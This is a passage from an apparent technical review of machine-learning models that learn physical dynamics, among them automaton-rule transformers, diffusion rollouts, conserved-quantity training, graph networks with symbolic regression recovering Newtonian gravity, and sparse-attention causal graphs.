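The trained transformers also appear to learn this pairing without being given it. Kazemian and colleagues found that the first layer gathers a cell's neighbourhood from the previous frame, so each earlier cell carries the neighbourhood that preceded it. Guo and Liu attached this information by hand. The second layer compares the neighbourhood of the cell being predicted with those of earlier cells, and averages the states that followed the matches. When Kazemian and colleagues blocked attention to the cells involved in either step, accuracy fell, while blocking the same number of random cells had little effect.

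### Settling each frame before the next

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over several steps. The standard one in this study generated all eight future frames together. It completed no rollouts on unseen rules and only 24.9% on the Game of Life. The fourth frame is still changing while the model generates the fifth, so the model has no definite state from which to compute the fifth.

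Causal freezing, a method from video generation, changes the order so that the model finishes one frame, holds it fixed, and uses it as clean input for the next. Guo and Liu applied this to an eight-layer diffusion model without changing its weights or the number of times they ran the network. On the Game of Life, completed rollouts rose from 42.2% to 99.9%.

The frame-by-frame results suggest that this happens because a network of limited depth can apply the rule only a few times in one pass. When the eight-layer model generated all the frames together, the first four were nearly always perfect, but the fifth was perfect only 54% of the time. With four layers, the sharp drop in accuracy came one frame earlier.

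Freezing made almost no difference for billiard balls that moved in straight lines at constant speed. The model completed 99.2% of those rollouts when it generated the frames together and 100% with freezing. A ball's position $k$ frames ahead is $x+kv$, so a network can compute any later frame directly, much as a Keplerian model continues an ellipse. The Game of Life has no such general formula, so a model has to work through the steps in order.

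However, the model doesn't have to fix frames one at a time. When a further test let it fix every frame it was confident about after each pass, it still completed 99.8% of Game of Life rollouts, in an average of 1.6 passes instead of eight. This fits the four-frame limit, since two passes can cover eight frames. But billiards needed slightly more passes (1.97), and its completion rate fell to 95.2%, although Guo and Liu had predicted that the Game of Life would need more passes. Their explanation therefore doesn't fully account for the difference between the two worlds.

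Pairing is still needed when frames are frozen in order. On unseen rules, the same plain diffusion model stayed below 17% with either order. A model with built-in two-frame pairing rose from 4.5% to 27.9% when Guo and Liu froze its frames in order, and to 99.4% when they also trained it that way.

The effects on continuous equations were small and mixed. Freezing increased the error by about 6% in all three runs for a wave that drifts and spreads, but reduced it by about 6% for Burgers' equation, which describes a wave that also steepens into a front. Giving the model the differences between adjacent frames, as a form of pairing, helped slightly on average in the simpler equation and not at all in Burgers'. Freezing may matter less here partly because these waves, unlike the cells of an automaton, have no exact values for a model to settle on, but Guo and Liu didn't test the cause.

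### When no earlier case matches

At level 4, a model needs a row of the table that doesn't appear in the observed frames. In every rule at this level, a black cell and a white cell with the same number of black neighbours have opposite outcomes if that number is three or four. If a white cell with three black neighbours turns black in the history, then a black cell with three must turn white.

A model that only looks up matches can't do this. The 2,625-parameter model fell from 100% to 42.2%. It reached 99.5% after Guo and Liu had it read its memory four times in succession and weighted the training loss toward these cases. The four-layer standard transformer with attached neighbourhoods reached 97.2% without either change. Such gaps occur naturally in only about one in 5,000 sequences, so Guo and Liu made them 10% of the training data. Without the added cases, a CNN with built-in pairing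 did worse in every run, while a diffusion model did about as well as before.

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, also tested whether a network can fill in a missing row, but with a different source of evidence. The main example is a line of cells in which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbors are 1. The rule table has eight rows, and Gray left the outcomes of one row out of the training loss. Similar patterns are misleading here because changing any one cell flips the outcome. For example, 110 gives 0, but 010, 100 and 111 all give 1. A two-layer transformer could still recover the missing row, because a wrong value for it leads to errors one step later in cells that the loss does cover.

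Recovery depended heavily on the training method. In the first 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs succeeded. With 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on the patterns that had failed at first. The model also had to predict several steps in a row and pass its probabilities forward without rounding them, so that training could trace a later error back to its source. On a larger rule with 8 of 32 rows hidden, all ten runs succeeded this way. One of ten succeeded when Gray rounded the predictions between steps, and none did when the model predicted only a single step.

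Gray's experiment shows that a transformer can learn an exact local rule without built-in locality, though locality still helped. On the larger rule, the transformer averaged 96.7% on the hidden rows, while a convolutional network restricted to nearby cells got all of them right. The paper's title is broader than the experiment. The transformer trained on one rule, and its training data included the consequences of the missing row. Guo and Liu's models have to infer a new rule from eight frames after training has ended, so Gray's result doesn't show that a standard transformer could do their task. The transformers of Kazemian and colleagues are much closer to a counterexample.

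## Building in more physics: conserved quantities, geometry and equations

Limiting a model's context to two positions builds in very little physics. Researchers can build in more, for instance by training a network to calculate a planet's energy, or by having its last step compute acceleration as force divided by mass. These stronger priors often improve forecasts, though in controlled comparisons much of the gain came from something other than the physics being tested. The strongest priors have also produced a written equation, which the short-context transformer has not.

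### Training on conserved quantities

Christou and colleagues kept most of the design that had failed to learn forces, including next-token prediction with binned coordinates and the full history. They trained it on 100,000 systems of one star and one planet. During training, extra output layers also had to calculate physical quantities from the transformer's internal vector for the planet. For a planet of mass $m$ and a star of mass $M$, with $\mu=mM/(m+M)$, the targets were force, energy and angular momentum:

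$$F=-\frac{GmM\,r}{|r|^3},\qquad H=\tfrac12\mu|v|^2-\frac{GmM}{|r|},\qquad L_z=\mu(xv_y-yv_x).$$

Each model was trained on a chosen subset of these. Training added 0.1 times the squared error of each extra output to the ordinary loss, which changed weights that the token predictor also used. Forecasts did not use the extra outputs, so any improvement had to come from the token predictor.

Energy and angular momentum are conserved, meaning they stay constant throughout the orbit. They describe the ellipse rather than the force at any one point, so training a network to calculate them favours a Keplerian model over a Newtonian one, if it favours either.

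Each model then received 32 frames from each of 16 new systems and generated 128 more. Over three training runs, angular-momentum training reduced the mean squared position error from 1.08 to 0.14 AU². Most of that reduction comes from one run, in which the ordinary model's error was 2.97 and the matching angular-momentum model's was 0.22. In the other two runs, the errors were 0.18 compared with 0.15, and 0.08 compared with 0.07. The 95% interval for the change, taken over the test systems, runs from a reduction of 2.75 to an increase of 0.02. With two more runs, the median error was 0.18 for the ordinary models and 0.13 for those trained with angular momentum.

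It isn't clear that conservation caused even this smaller gain. As a control, Christou and colleagues trained models to calculate a similar but non-conserved quantity based on $r\cdot v$. These models beat the angular-momentum models in two of five runs, although one of them failed badly. In another control, both models received velocities and masses as inputs. Angular-momentum training still lowered the average error from 0.23 to 0.14, but it gave the lower error in only three of five runs, and the forecasts conserved angular momentum far worse (a drift of 15.1 against 0.66).

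Most of the forecasts also test only part of one orbit, because the simulated stars have at most about 1% of the sun's mass and their planets move slowly. With a total mass of 0.01 suns, a planet at 16 AU takes 640 years to complete an orbit. The 128 frames cover 62 years at the longer of the two time steps and 2.4 years at the shorter.

### An adapter that reads two frames

Christou and colleagues also built geometry into a version of the model that predicts each planet's displacement relative to its star. They added a small network, the pairwise adapter, which reads the latest two frames. Let $r$ be the vector from the planet to another body, and $w$ the change in that vector since the previous frame. The adapter receives only $|r|^2$, $|w|^2$ and $r\cdot w$, which stay the same when someone rotates the whole scene. From these it computes two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and proposes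 the planet's next displacement:

$$d=\sum_{\text{other bodies}}(\alpha\,r+\beta\,w).$$

Since $r$ and $w$ rotate with the scene, $d$ does too. The adapter then raises the scores of tokens near the proposal and adds a message to the transformer's input. A learned gate controls the strength of both.

This formula can express Newton's law. If the star is at rest, $\beta=-1$ repeats the planet's last displacement and $\alpha=GM\Delta t^2/|r|^3$ adds the star's pull, which together give the Störmer–Verlet update. The adapter doesn't receive the star's mass or the time step, but on a circular orbit $|w|^2/|r|^2$ gives almost exactly the same $\alpha$. Plotting the trained $\alpha$ against distance would be an easy way to check whether the network had learned anything like this.

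The adapter reduced the average error from 0.203 to 0.063 AU² and helped in all three runs, with a 95% interval for the improvement of 0.003 to 0.39. To check whether the extra weights alone explained this, Christou and colleagues built a generic adapter of nearly the same size that received the raw components of $r$ and $w$. Over five runs and 12 rotations of the test systems, the average error was 0.113 with the geometric adapter and 0.241 with the generic one. The geometric adapter had the lower error in four of the five runs over all the rotations, but in only two on unrotated systems, so its clearest benefit is consistency when the systems are rotated.

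Two frames would not have been enough. At the shorter time step, the planet at 16 AU moves about 0.003 AU between frames, while a bin is 0.014 AU wide. The latest two frames therefore usually put it in the same bin, and only older frames can reveal its velocity.

The adapter also failed when the number of bodies changed. In a separate test, Christou and colleagues added a second planet that had no effect on the first. The error for the first planet rose from 0.62 to between 4,400 and 12,800 AU², depending on where they put the second. Predicting that the first planet stays where it is would have given an error of 5.1 AU². The adapter's three inputs include no mass and no label for the star, so it probably treated the new planet as a second star. Forecasting each planet separately, paired with the star, solved the problem, but only because planets in these simulations don't pull on one another.

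### Better forces without better forecasts

To test how well the models represented force, Christou and colleagues gave each one a new linear output layer and trained the whole network on 25 force labels from each of 16 orbits. These were eight orbits named after the solar system's planets, each at both time steps. They scored each model at 424 other points per orbit by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. Some models also had a temporal loss, which trains the network to predict how its internal vector for a body will change, given how far the body moves.

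| Model | Forecast error (AU², three runs) | Force-direction cosine (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary, trained on angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary, trained on force | 4.88 | 0.28 |
| Relative coordinates | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Relative coordinates, temporal loss | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Pairwise adapter | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Pairwise adapter, temporal loss | 0.14 | 0.29 |

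The model with the best forecasts has the least accurate force directions in the table. Training on the force itself gave the worst forecasts, but its three runs varied so much (standard deviation 6.3) that the average means little. In a later comparison over five runs, angular-momentum training had little effect on the accuracy of the force directions (0.289, against 0.294 for the ordinary model).

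The model with relative coordinates and the temporal loss scored highest on force, and Christou and colleagues tested it on changed orbits without further training. When they set the eccentricity to 0.45, its cosine was 0.51, against 0.31 for the ordinary model. When they doubled the star's mass, it was 0.41 against 0.27. It scored higher than the ordinary model on 12 of the 16 orbits in each test. But the scores varied by about 0.3 from orbit to orbit, and all came from a single pretraining run.

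A cosine of 0.51 is also only slightly higher than a constant prediction would score. A planet on an elongated orbit spends most of its time far from the star, so always predicting the direction from the far end of the orbit toward the star is often roughly right. Over a full revolution, the average cosine of this prediction equals the eccentricity, here 0.45. Christou and colleagues found the same problem in a model trained on force. On one such orbit, replacing the model's predictions with their average raised the cosine from 0.37 to 0.39. Doubling the star's mass doesn't test the force law much either, because the direction of the force doesn't depend on mass.

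In a stricter test, they froze four of the networks and fitted a linear probe for acceleration. The errors were between 0.987 and 0.994, where always predicting zero would give an error of 1. The pairwise adapter had improved the forecasts without making acceleration any easier to read from the networks.

The force output and the token predictor share most of the network, but nothing makes the predictor use the force, and using it would improve predictions little at these time steps. At the longer step, gravity bends the path of the planet at 16 AU by about 0.0004 AU per frame, or a fortieth of a bin, so even a perfect force would rarely change the next token. Over 62 years, though, the same pull moves the planet about 3 AU away from a straight line. Training on one step at a time therefore barely rewards computing the force, even though it matters greatly in a long rollout.

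### Learned mechanics for pendulums

For video, Christou and colleagues made the learned physics produce the forecast itself. Their baseline was a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts features of the next image instead of its pixels. It received two images of a pendulum or a spring, predicted 400 steps (20 seconds) of features, and converted them into positions and velocities. Their alternative, Physics-JEPA, reads position $q$ and velocity $v$ from the same two images once, and then steps them forward with

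$$\dot q=v,\qquad \dot v=-V'(q)-d(q)\,v,$$

where dots mean rates of change. The network learns the potential energy $V$ and, for damped systems, the friction $d$. Without friction, the energy $\tfrac12v^2+V(q)$ cannot change, because its rate of change is $v\dot v+V'(q)\dot q=0$. This holds for any $V$ the network learns, including a wrong one.

Hamiltonian neural networks, which Greydanus and co-authors introduced in 2019, learn a single function, the energy $H(q,p)$ of positions and momenta. They compute the motion from its partial derivatives, $\dot q=\partial H/\partial p$ and $\dot p=-\partial H/\partial q$. Lagrangian networks instead derive the motion from a learned function of positions and velocities, so the momenta don't have to be worked out beforehand.

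Learned mechanics reduced the error in the pendulum's angle from 0.881 to 0.221 radians for a simple pendulum and from 1.126 to 0.045 radians for a damped one. These errors are averages over three runs, and every run improved. But Physics-JEPA differs from the baseline in several ways, including its training on the simulator's accelerations. Christou and colleagues therefore added a control that predicts acceleration without an energy function. The control starts from the same decoded state as Physics-JEPA and uses the same labels and integration method.

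| System | Predicted features | Energy-based mechanics | Free acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pendulum (radians) | 0.881 | 0.215 | 0.248 |
| Damped pendulum (radians) | 1.126 | 0.0448 | 0.0446 |
| Spring (metres) | 3.149 | 0.679 | 0.679 |
| Double pendulum, upper arm (radians) | 0.571 | 0.178 | 0.180 |
| Double pendulum, lower arm (radians) | 1.117 | 0.246 | 0.249 |

The last two columns average five runs, while the first averages three runs for the single pendulums and has only one run for the others. Free acceleration keeps about 95% of the gain on the simple pendulum and nearly all of it elsewhere. Stepping a compact state forward with a learned acceleration mattered most. This agrees with a 2022 study by Gruver and co-authors, which, according to Christou and colleagues, traced the apparent advantage of Hamiltonian networks largely to their coordinates and to modelling acceleration.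 The energy function did make the motion more consistent, with energy drifting 39 times less on the simple pendulum.

For the spring, energy drifted ten times less, but accuracy did not improve. A forecast can conserve energy perfectly and still swing too widely if the model's estimate of the initial state is wrong.

The learned law was also specific to the pendulum it was learned from. The error rose to 0.99 radians, slightly worse than the baseline's 0.90, when the rod was 1.5 times as long but still drawn at its old length. Changing only the colour of the bob raised the error from 0.22 to 0.90. Christou and colleagues then let the model estimate the ratio of gravity to length from a short stretch of observations. This nearly eliminated the error when the observations were exact positions and velocities, but reduced it only from 0.75 to 0.62 when they were images. In a related experiment,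 cleaning up the velocity estimates cut the error in that ratio from 21% to 12%, but the forecasts got worse.

### Networks with a place for the force

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues extracted equations from a trained graph network, which represents particles as nodes and their interactions as links. One small network computes a message for each pair of particles. The graph network adds up the messages that reach a particle, and another small network converts the sum into that particle's acceleration. This design follows Newtonian mechanics, in which the sum of the forces on a particle determines its acceleration, but it doesn't specify a force law.

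Cranmer and colleagues trained these networks on simulations of four or eight particles under six force laws, then compared the messages with the true forces. The table gives the $R^2$ between the messages and the forces in two dimensions.

| Force | 100 message components | 2 components | 100 components with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $1/r$ | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
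| $1/r^2$ | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Electric charge | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The penalty is proportional to the size of the messages, so the network uses as few components as it can. It worked for three of these forces and failed completely for the fourth. The three designs predicted accelerations about equally well, so limiting the messages changed what they contained much more than how well the network predicted. (The comparison used only the two most variable components, so the unlimited networks may have held the force spread over all hundred.)

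The limit works because forces add up. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, and ignore their masses. The second small network, $\phi$, must then turn a single message $e_k$ into the force $f_k$, and the sum of several messages into the sum of their forces:

$$\phi\Big(\sum_k e_k\Big)=\sum_k f_k=\sum_k\phi(e_k).$$

Only a linear function does this. If the messages have as many components as the force, $\phi$ is also invertible, so each message must be a linear transformation of the true force.

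Cranmer and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on the messages. Their program combined variables and operations at random, kept the formulas that fitted best, and varied them again. To choose among formulas of different length, they took the one with the largest drop in the logarithm of the error for each symbol it added. If four more symbols cut the error from 0.5 to 0.005, for example, the score is $\ln(100)/4=1.15$. If another four cut it only to 0.004, their score is 0.06, and the shorter formula wins. For gravity in three dimensions, one message component came out as

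$$\frac{m_2\,(0.021\,\Delta x-0.077\,\Delta y)}{r^3},$$

which is the inverse-square force measured along a slanted axis. The particle's own mass is missing because it cancels out of its acceleration. The search recovered many of the simulated laws this way, though not all. A Hamiltonian version of the network gave energies instead, including the correct $q_1q_2/r$ for electric charges.

Searching the parts separately also makes the problem manageable. If a law consists of two nested functions with a billion candidates for each, a direct search covers $10^{18}$ combinations. With a trained network standing in for each function, the two separate searches cover two billion candidates in total.

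### Newton's law from the solar system

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. It used positions and velocities from NASA's Horizons service at half-hour intervals, with 30 years of data for training and three for validation. Horizons computes its positions from a gravitational model fitted to observations, so the data were already consistent with a law of gravity, although the paper describes them as real observations.

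The network computed a force for each of the 465 pairs of bodies and applied it to the two bodies with opposite signs, following Newton's third law. It then added up the forces on each body and divided by a trainable number, which plays the role of mass in Newton's second law. Lemos and colleagues fixed the sun's number at 1 and trained the other 30 along with the force function. They also rotated the solar system at random during training and gave the network distances on a logarithmic scale.

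The network's accelerations were typically wrong by about 4%, and its rollouts drifted away from the true orbits after several months. Its masses were off by 9.1% on average, with the largest errors for bodies that hardly affect any other in the data, such as Mercury and Venus. Lemos and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on 500 samples of the force function. The search tested more than 100 million formulas, and the winner was

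$$F=-\frac{G\,M_1M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r,$$

with a value of $G$ close to the true one. When they put this formula in place of the network's force function and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%, and the forecasts were as good as those from Newton's law with the correct masses. The formula was therefore more accurate than the network it came from.

| What Lemos and colleagues supplied | What the data determined |
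|---|---|
| Accelerations as the quantity to predict | How the force depends on distance |
| Newton's second and third laws | How the force depends on the two masses |
| Forces that depend only on the separation of two bodies and their masses | The masses of 30 bodies relative to the sun |
| The same behaviour in every place and direction | The gravitational constant |
| Four arithmetic operations, the distance as an input, and a preference for short formulas | Which short formula fits |

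Even the direction of the force follows from the left-hand column. Suppose the force depends only on the separation vector and the masses, and the law is the same in every direction. Rotating the scene about the line between the two bodies leaves the separation vector unchanged, so it must also leave the force unchanged, which is possible only if the force points along that line. If the network respected the symmetry exactly, the data had to determine only one function, $f(m_1,m_2,r)$.

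### Do such systems find only what researchers put in?

*From Kepler to Newton* raises this objection to earlier "AI physicist" systems, describing their priors as effectively "baking in" the physics. Lemos and colleagues largely concede the point. They write that their result was possible only with inductive biases, and that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions.

Built-in assumptions can contain much of a discovery. *AI Feynman*, a symbolic regression program from 2020, had rediscovered a hundred equations from a physics textbook. In *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), researchers used it to look for the orbit of Mars in astronomical observations, but they had to add biases that let it change the frame of reference and reduce the number of dimensions. Kepler had needed the same two steps, from an Earth-centred view to a sun-centred one and from three dimensions to a plane,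 and they were arguably the harder part of his discovery.

An architecture can fix the general form of a law without fixing the law itself. Cranmer and colleagues used the same kind of network for springs, charges and several kinds of gravity, and which formula they recovered depended on the data. Nothing in the design favoured $1/r^2$ over $1/r$. The design does, however, exclude laws of other forms. The solar-system network's force function took only separations and masses as inputs, so it could not have represented air resistance, which depends on velocity.

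Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem without a known answer, so they can't have built the answer in. Using a simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, they trained a graph network to predict the density around each clump from the masses and positions of its neighbours. Symbolic regression gave a new formula with an average error of 0.088, against 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. The new formula has seven adjustable constants and the old one three, so some of the improvement may come from added flexibility. A second run gave a stronger result. It left the densest 20% of cases out of training, and on those cases the network's error more than doubled, from 0.063 to 0.142, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. The formula isn't a law of motion, and there is no true equation to check it against.

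*From Kepler to Newton* responds that a weak prior leaves more possibilities open. A limit of two positions allows any rule that computes the next position from the last two, including rules with air resistance and physically implausible rules. It also allows the Keplerian route, so it constrains the network much less than a graph network's structure does. The drawback is that a transformer has no designated component for the force. In a graph network, researchers know which component represents the force before they know what it computes, so they can sample it and search for a formula. Liu and co-authors found the force in their short-context transformer by comparing its activations with the true force, which they had to know already.

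### From a probe to an equation

Extracting an equation from a trained transformer requires a quantity to search on that can be chosen without already knowing the equation. The search also depends on the network having learned a consistent law. Vafa and colleagues ran such a search on the original orbit model's force predictions and got formulas that made no physical sense.

The short context may avoid the problem. A network that reads two positions in a plane is a function of four numbers, few enough for symbolic regression to work from its inputs and outputs without examining the network's internals. With 100 positions there would be 200 inputs. A researcher could give the network many pairs of positions, subtract the straight-line continuation from each prediction, and divide by $\Delta t^2$ to estimate the acceleration. On a circle of radius 2 with $\Delta t=0.2$, an accurate prediction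 gives a value within about 0.04% of the inverse-square one. A search over such values might well return $-r/|r|^3$ without using the true force. Close to the star, the time step is too long for this estimate, and the search would find a more complicated formula.

With clean data and a single planet, one could run the same search directly on the recorded positions, without a network. A network becomes useful when the data are noisy, or when the masses are unknown and many forces act at once, as in the solar system. Subtracting the straight-line continuation also assumes that acceleration is the quantity to explain, which is most of Newton's second law. Lemos and colleagues built that law in from the start.

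## Sparse attention between objects

The graph networks that recovered Newton's law of gravity could add up a force for every pair of bodies because gravity acts between all of them at all times. Rolling balls interact only while they touch, so a model of them can use a local rule that considers only the few objects affecting each ball at that moment.

*SPARTAN* (Lei et al., 2025; first posted November 2024) describes a transformer with sparse attention between objects. Training penalises connections between objects, and the network can keep different connections from moment to moment. Its predictions were about as accurate as an ordinary transformer's, and irrelevant objects disturbed them much less. It is less certain that the remaining connections are causal.

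### Local causal graphs

A local causal graph contains the dependencies that are active in the current state. It has a link from object $j$ to object $i$ if changing $j$ now, with everything else held fixed, would change what $i$ does next. If balls 1 and 2 are touching and ball 3 is far away, the graph links 1 and 2 in both directions and has no links between 3 and the other balls. A global graph has to hold in every state, so it needs a link between every pair that might ever collide.

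Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, checked how common each kind of sparsity is in simulated robot tasks. Global sparsity was rare. Local sparsity occurred in clusters, for instance during contact, and only in some parts of the state.

Attention weights don't provide the local graph directly. They are always positive, so every object gives every other object some weight. Ignoring weights below a threshold doesn't solve this, because a weight doesn't measure influence. A weight of 0.9 has no effect if later layers discard the value it multiplies, and a weight of 0.01 can matter if the value is large. Information from ball 3 can also reach ball 1 through ball 2, even if ball 1 never attends to ball 3.

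### Gates and a penalty on paths

SPARTAN represents each object as one token. In the simulated environments, the picture of a moving ball also shows where it was in the previous step or two. This reveals its velocity, so the model needs only one time step of context.

Each layer has a gate for every pair of tokens. Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, reuse the design and describe it as

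$$A_{ij}\sim\text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\big),\qquad h_i=\frac{\sum_j A_{ij}\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt d)\,v_j}{\sum_j\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt d)}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the attention score into the probability that the gate is open. The gate is open 99.8% of the time at a score of 6, half the time at 0, and 0.2% of the time at −6. If the gate is closed, $A_{ij}=0$ and object $i$ receives no value from object $j$ in that layer.

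To catch indirect influence, SPARTAN counts paths through the whole network. With two layers the count is

$$\bar A=(A^2+I)(A^1+I),$$

where $A^1$ and $A^2$ are the gates of the first and second layer, and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connections, which carry each token forward. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the number of paths from object $j$ to object $i$.

In the three-ball example with balls 1 and 2 touching, the left-hand matrix below gives the paths if these two read each other in the first layer and every other gate is closed. The right-hand matrix gives the paths if they read each other in the second layer instead, and ball 2 needlessly reads ball 3 in the first.

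$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The entries add up to 5 on the left and 7 on the right. One unnecessary gate has created two paths, because ball 2 passes on to ball 1 what it read from ball 3. A penalty on open gates would have counted only one extra. SPARTAN penalises the sum of the path matrix, averaged over the training data. (This also discourages repetition. If the two balls read each other in both layers, the graph is still correct, but the sum rises to 9.)

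### Balancing paths against prediction error

Too weak a penalty leaves spurious links in place, and too strong a penalty removes real ones. Lei and co-authors set a target error $\tau$, equal to the error of a fully connected model, and look for the fewest paths that meet it:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\,|\bar A|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[\text{MSE}]\le\tau .$$

During training, a multiplier $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction error relative to the path penalty. It grows while the error is above $\tau$, so training prioritizes reducing the error, and shrinks once the error falls below $\tau$, so the network starts to close gates.

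For a given $\lambda$, the network minimises the average of $|\bar A|+\lambda\,\text{MSE}$ over all states. Opening a gate that adds one path therefore lowers this loss in a given state only if it reduces the squared error there by more than $1/\lambda$. This puts weak influences at a disadvantage, but not rare collisions, because their gates add to the penalty only in the states where they open. Jupiter's pull on the Earth, for example, is less than a ten-thousandth of the sun's, so a model trained this way would probably close the gate between them, although the pull's effect builds up over the years. The graph shows which influences matter for the next step at the chosen accuracy, and can leave out other real influences.

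### Predictions and recovered graphs

The tests used three environments. Interventional Pong is a version of the video game with four objects: a ball, two paddles and the score. The paddles follow the ball, so the ball always influences them, but they influence the ball only when they hit it. CREATE is a physics simulation in which three balls collide with one another and with a wall, climb a ladder, and fly out of a cannon. The third environment is real traffic recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, with about 50 vehicles and 800 map lines per scene. The model uses up to one second of motion to predict one vehicle's path over the next nine seconds.

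Lei and co-authors compared SPARTAN with an ordinary transformer and with a network that learns one fixed graph for all states. They scored each recovered graph by structural Hamming distance, roughly the number of links to add or remove to correct it. For traffic, the reference graph came from human labels, which they call subjective. The table gives the preprint's results, and lower is better throughout.

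| Measure and environment | SPARTAN | Transformer | Fixed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, Pong | 8.60 | 8.83 | 11.36 |
| Prediction error, CREATE | 246.6 | 265.5 | 277.4 |
| Prediction error, traffic | 0.52 | 0.51 | – |
| Graph distance, Pong | 1.51 | 6.37 | 5.42 |
| Graph distance, CREATE | 1.17 | 6.29 | 8.77 |
| Graph distance, traffic | 6.84 | 10.6 | – |

SPARTAN's prediction errors are 3% and 7% lower than the transformer's in the simulations and 2% higher in traffic. They are close partly because training keeps gates open until the error matches that of a fully connected model.

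The graph distances differ far more. Lei and co-authors built the transformer's graph by keeping the attention weights above a threshold, which they chose to bring the graph as close as possible to the true one. This favours the transformer, because choosing the threshold this way requires the true graph, which nobody would know in practice.

A high enough threshold removes every link, and an empty graph's distance is the number of true links. So if Lei and co-authors tried all thresholds, Pong must have at least 6.37 true links per frame on average. Only two links between different objects are always active there, so the count presumably includes each object's influence on itself, or links for changes in the rules. Lei and co-authors don't report results for a graph in which every object influences only itself, which would be a more informative baseline. In CREATE, where objects interact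 only when they meet, such a graph might do about as well as SPARTAN's.

### Removing irrelevant objects

For each object, the robustness test removed everything that had no true influence on it and measured how much the prediction error changed. This test doesn't depend on how anyone extracts or scores a graph.

| Model | Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 24.5% | 28.6% | 13.9% |
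| Transformer | 1,140% | 138% | 32.8% |
| Fixed graph | 22.2% | 73.6% | – |
| Transformer limited to nearest neighbours | – | – | 25.5% |

The nearest-neighbour limit helped in traffic, but less than learned gates did. Physical distance doesn't reliably show which cars matter, because a car far ahead in the same lane can matter more than a close one in the opposite lane. In Pong, the fixed graph was as robust as SPARTAN, although its graph distance was nearly as bad as the transformer's. This is another reason not to rely on graph distance.

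The transformer's very large change in Pong has two possible explanations. The transformer may use irrelevant objects to make its predictions, as Lei and co-authors conclude, or it may fail on scenes with fewer tokens than it ever saw in training. SPARTAN's random gates hide objects from one another throughout training, so it is trained with missing inputs. Training a transformer with objects randomly removed would separate the two explanations. (*Causal-JEPA*, a world model from 2026, is trained by masking whole objects.) The traffic results give a partial answer, since an earlier data-augmentation scheme designed to improve robustness reduced the change only to 22%.

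The change in SPARTAN's error when irrelevant objects are removed may come partly from its gates to those objects, which sometimes open at random. If they were always closed, one would expect no change. The attention formula may also contribute. As Baumgartner and colleagues print it, the denominator still includes objects behind closed gates, so removing one changes the scale of every remaining message.

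### Adapting to changed rules

Lei and co-authors also changed the rules of the simulations. In some versions of Pong, the ball follows a curve, the left paddle moves away from the ball, or gravity acts on one side of the field. SPARTAN represents each version with an intervention token, a learned vector that can be linked to objects through gates. If only the ball is linked to the token, the change affects only the ball. The training data identify the version but not which objects have changed. The penalty also covers these links, so it favours explanations in which few objects behave differently.

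After training, the model received five trajectories from an unlabeled version and searched for the intervention vector that predicted them best. SPARTAN had the lowest error across the versions. On versions from the training set, it often did as well as it would have with the version labeled.

The new versions of Pong only combined familiar changes, such as gravity on the left with altered bouncing off the paddles. In CREATE the rule changes were also familiar, but the scenes contained different numbers of objects. The paper acknowledges that an entirely new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports, might have no matching vector. The transformer differed from SPARTAN in two ways, because it had no sparse gates and it adapted by fine-tuning its weights instead of searching for a vector. The fixed-graph network also searched for a vector and still did worse than SPARTAN, so the search doesn't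 fully explain SPARTAN's advantage. The direct control would be a transformer without sparse gates that used the same search.

### When a sparse predictor finds causes

A sparse predictor is trained to use the smallest set of inputs that predicts well, and those inputs need not be causes. In Pong, both paddles follow the ball. If both always sat at exactly the ball's height, the right paddle would predict the left one as well as the ball does, and the false link would be penalized no more than the true one. The changed rules help distinguish the two links, because the right paddle becomes misleading when it mirrors its usual motion, while the ball still predicts the left paddle correctly.

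No penalty can make up for a cause that the model can't observe. Suppose a fan outside the picture sometimes blows across the table. The speed of ball 1 then helps show whether the fan is on, which improves the prediction for ball 2. A sparse predictor could therefore open a gate between two balls that never touch, and closing that gate would raise the prediction error.

A sparse predictor therefore needs two things to identify causes: tokens that include every important influence, and data varied enough to separate objects that usually move together. Training must also find the smallest graph, which it is not guaranteed to do. Lei and co-authors make no theoretical claim that their model identifies the true graph when the number of objects varies.

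It is also unclear whether a sparsity penalty is essential. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) argues that, under certain assumptions, an ordinary forecasting transformer can identify causes without one. The method infers these causes from gradients, which measure how much each prediction changes when an input changes slightly. By this argument, the penalty is unnecessary with unlimited data, though it helps when data are limited. The graph distances for SPARTAN don't contradict this, because they compare SPARTAN only with thresholded attention weights. They show that attention weights are a poor guide to the graph, but the transformer's gradients might have revealed a more accurate graph.

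Gradients also need a threshold. *Transforming Causality* (2025) divides each variable's gradients by the largest one and keeps those above a level the user chooses. The largest gradient always becomes 1, so the method assigns every variable at least one cause, even if it has none.

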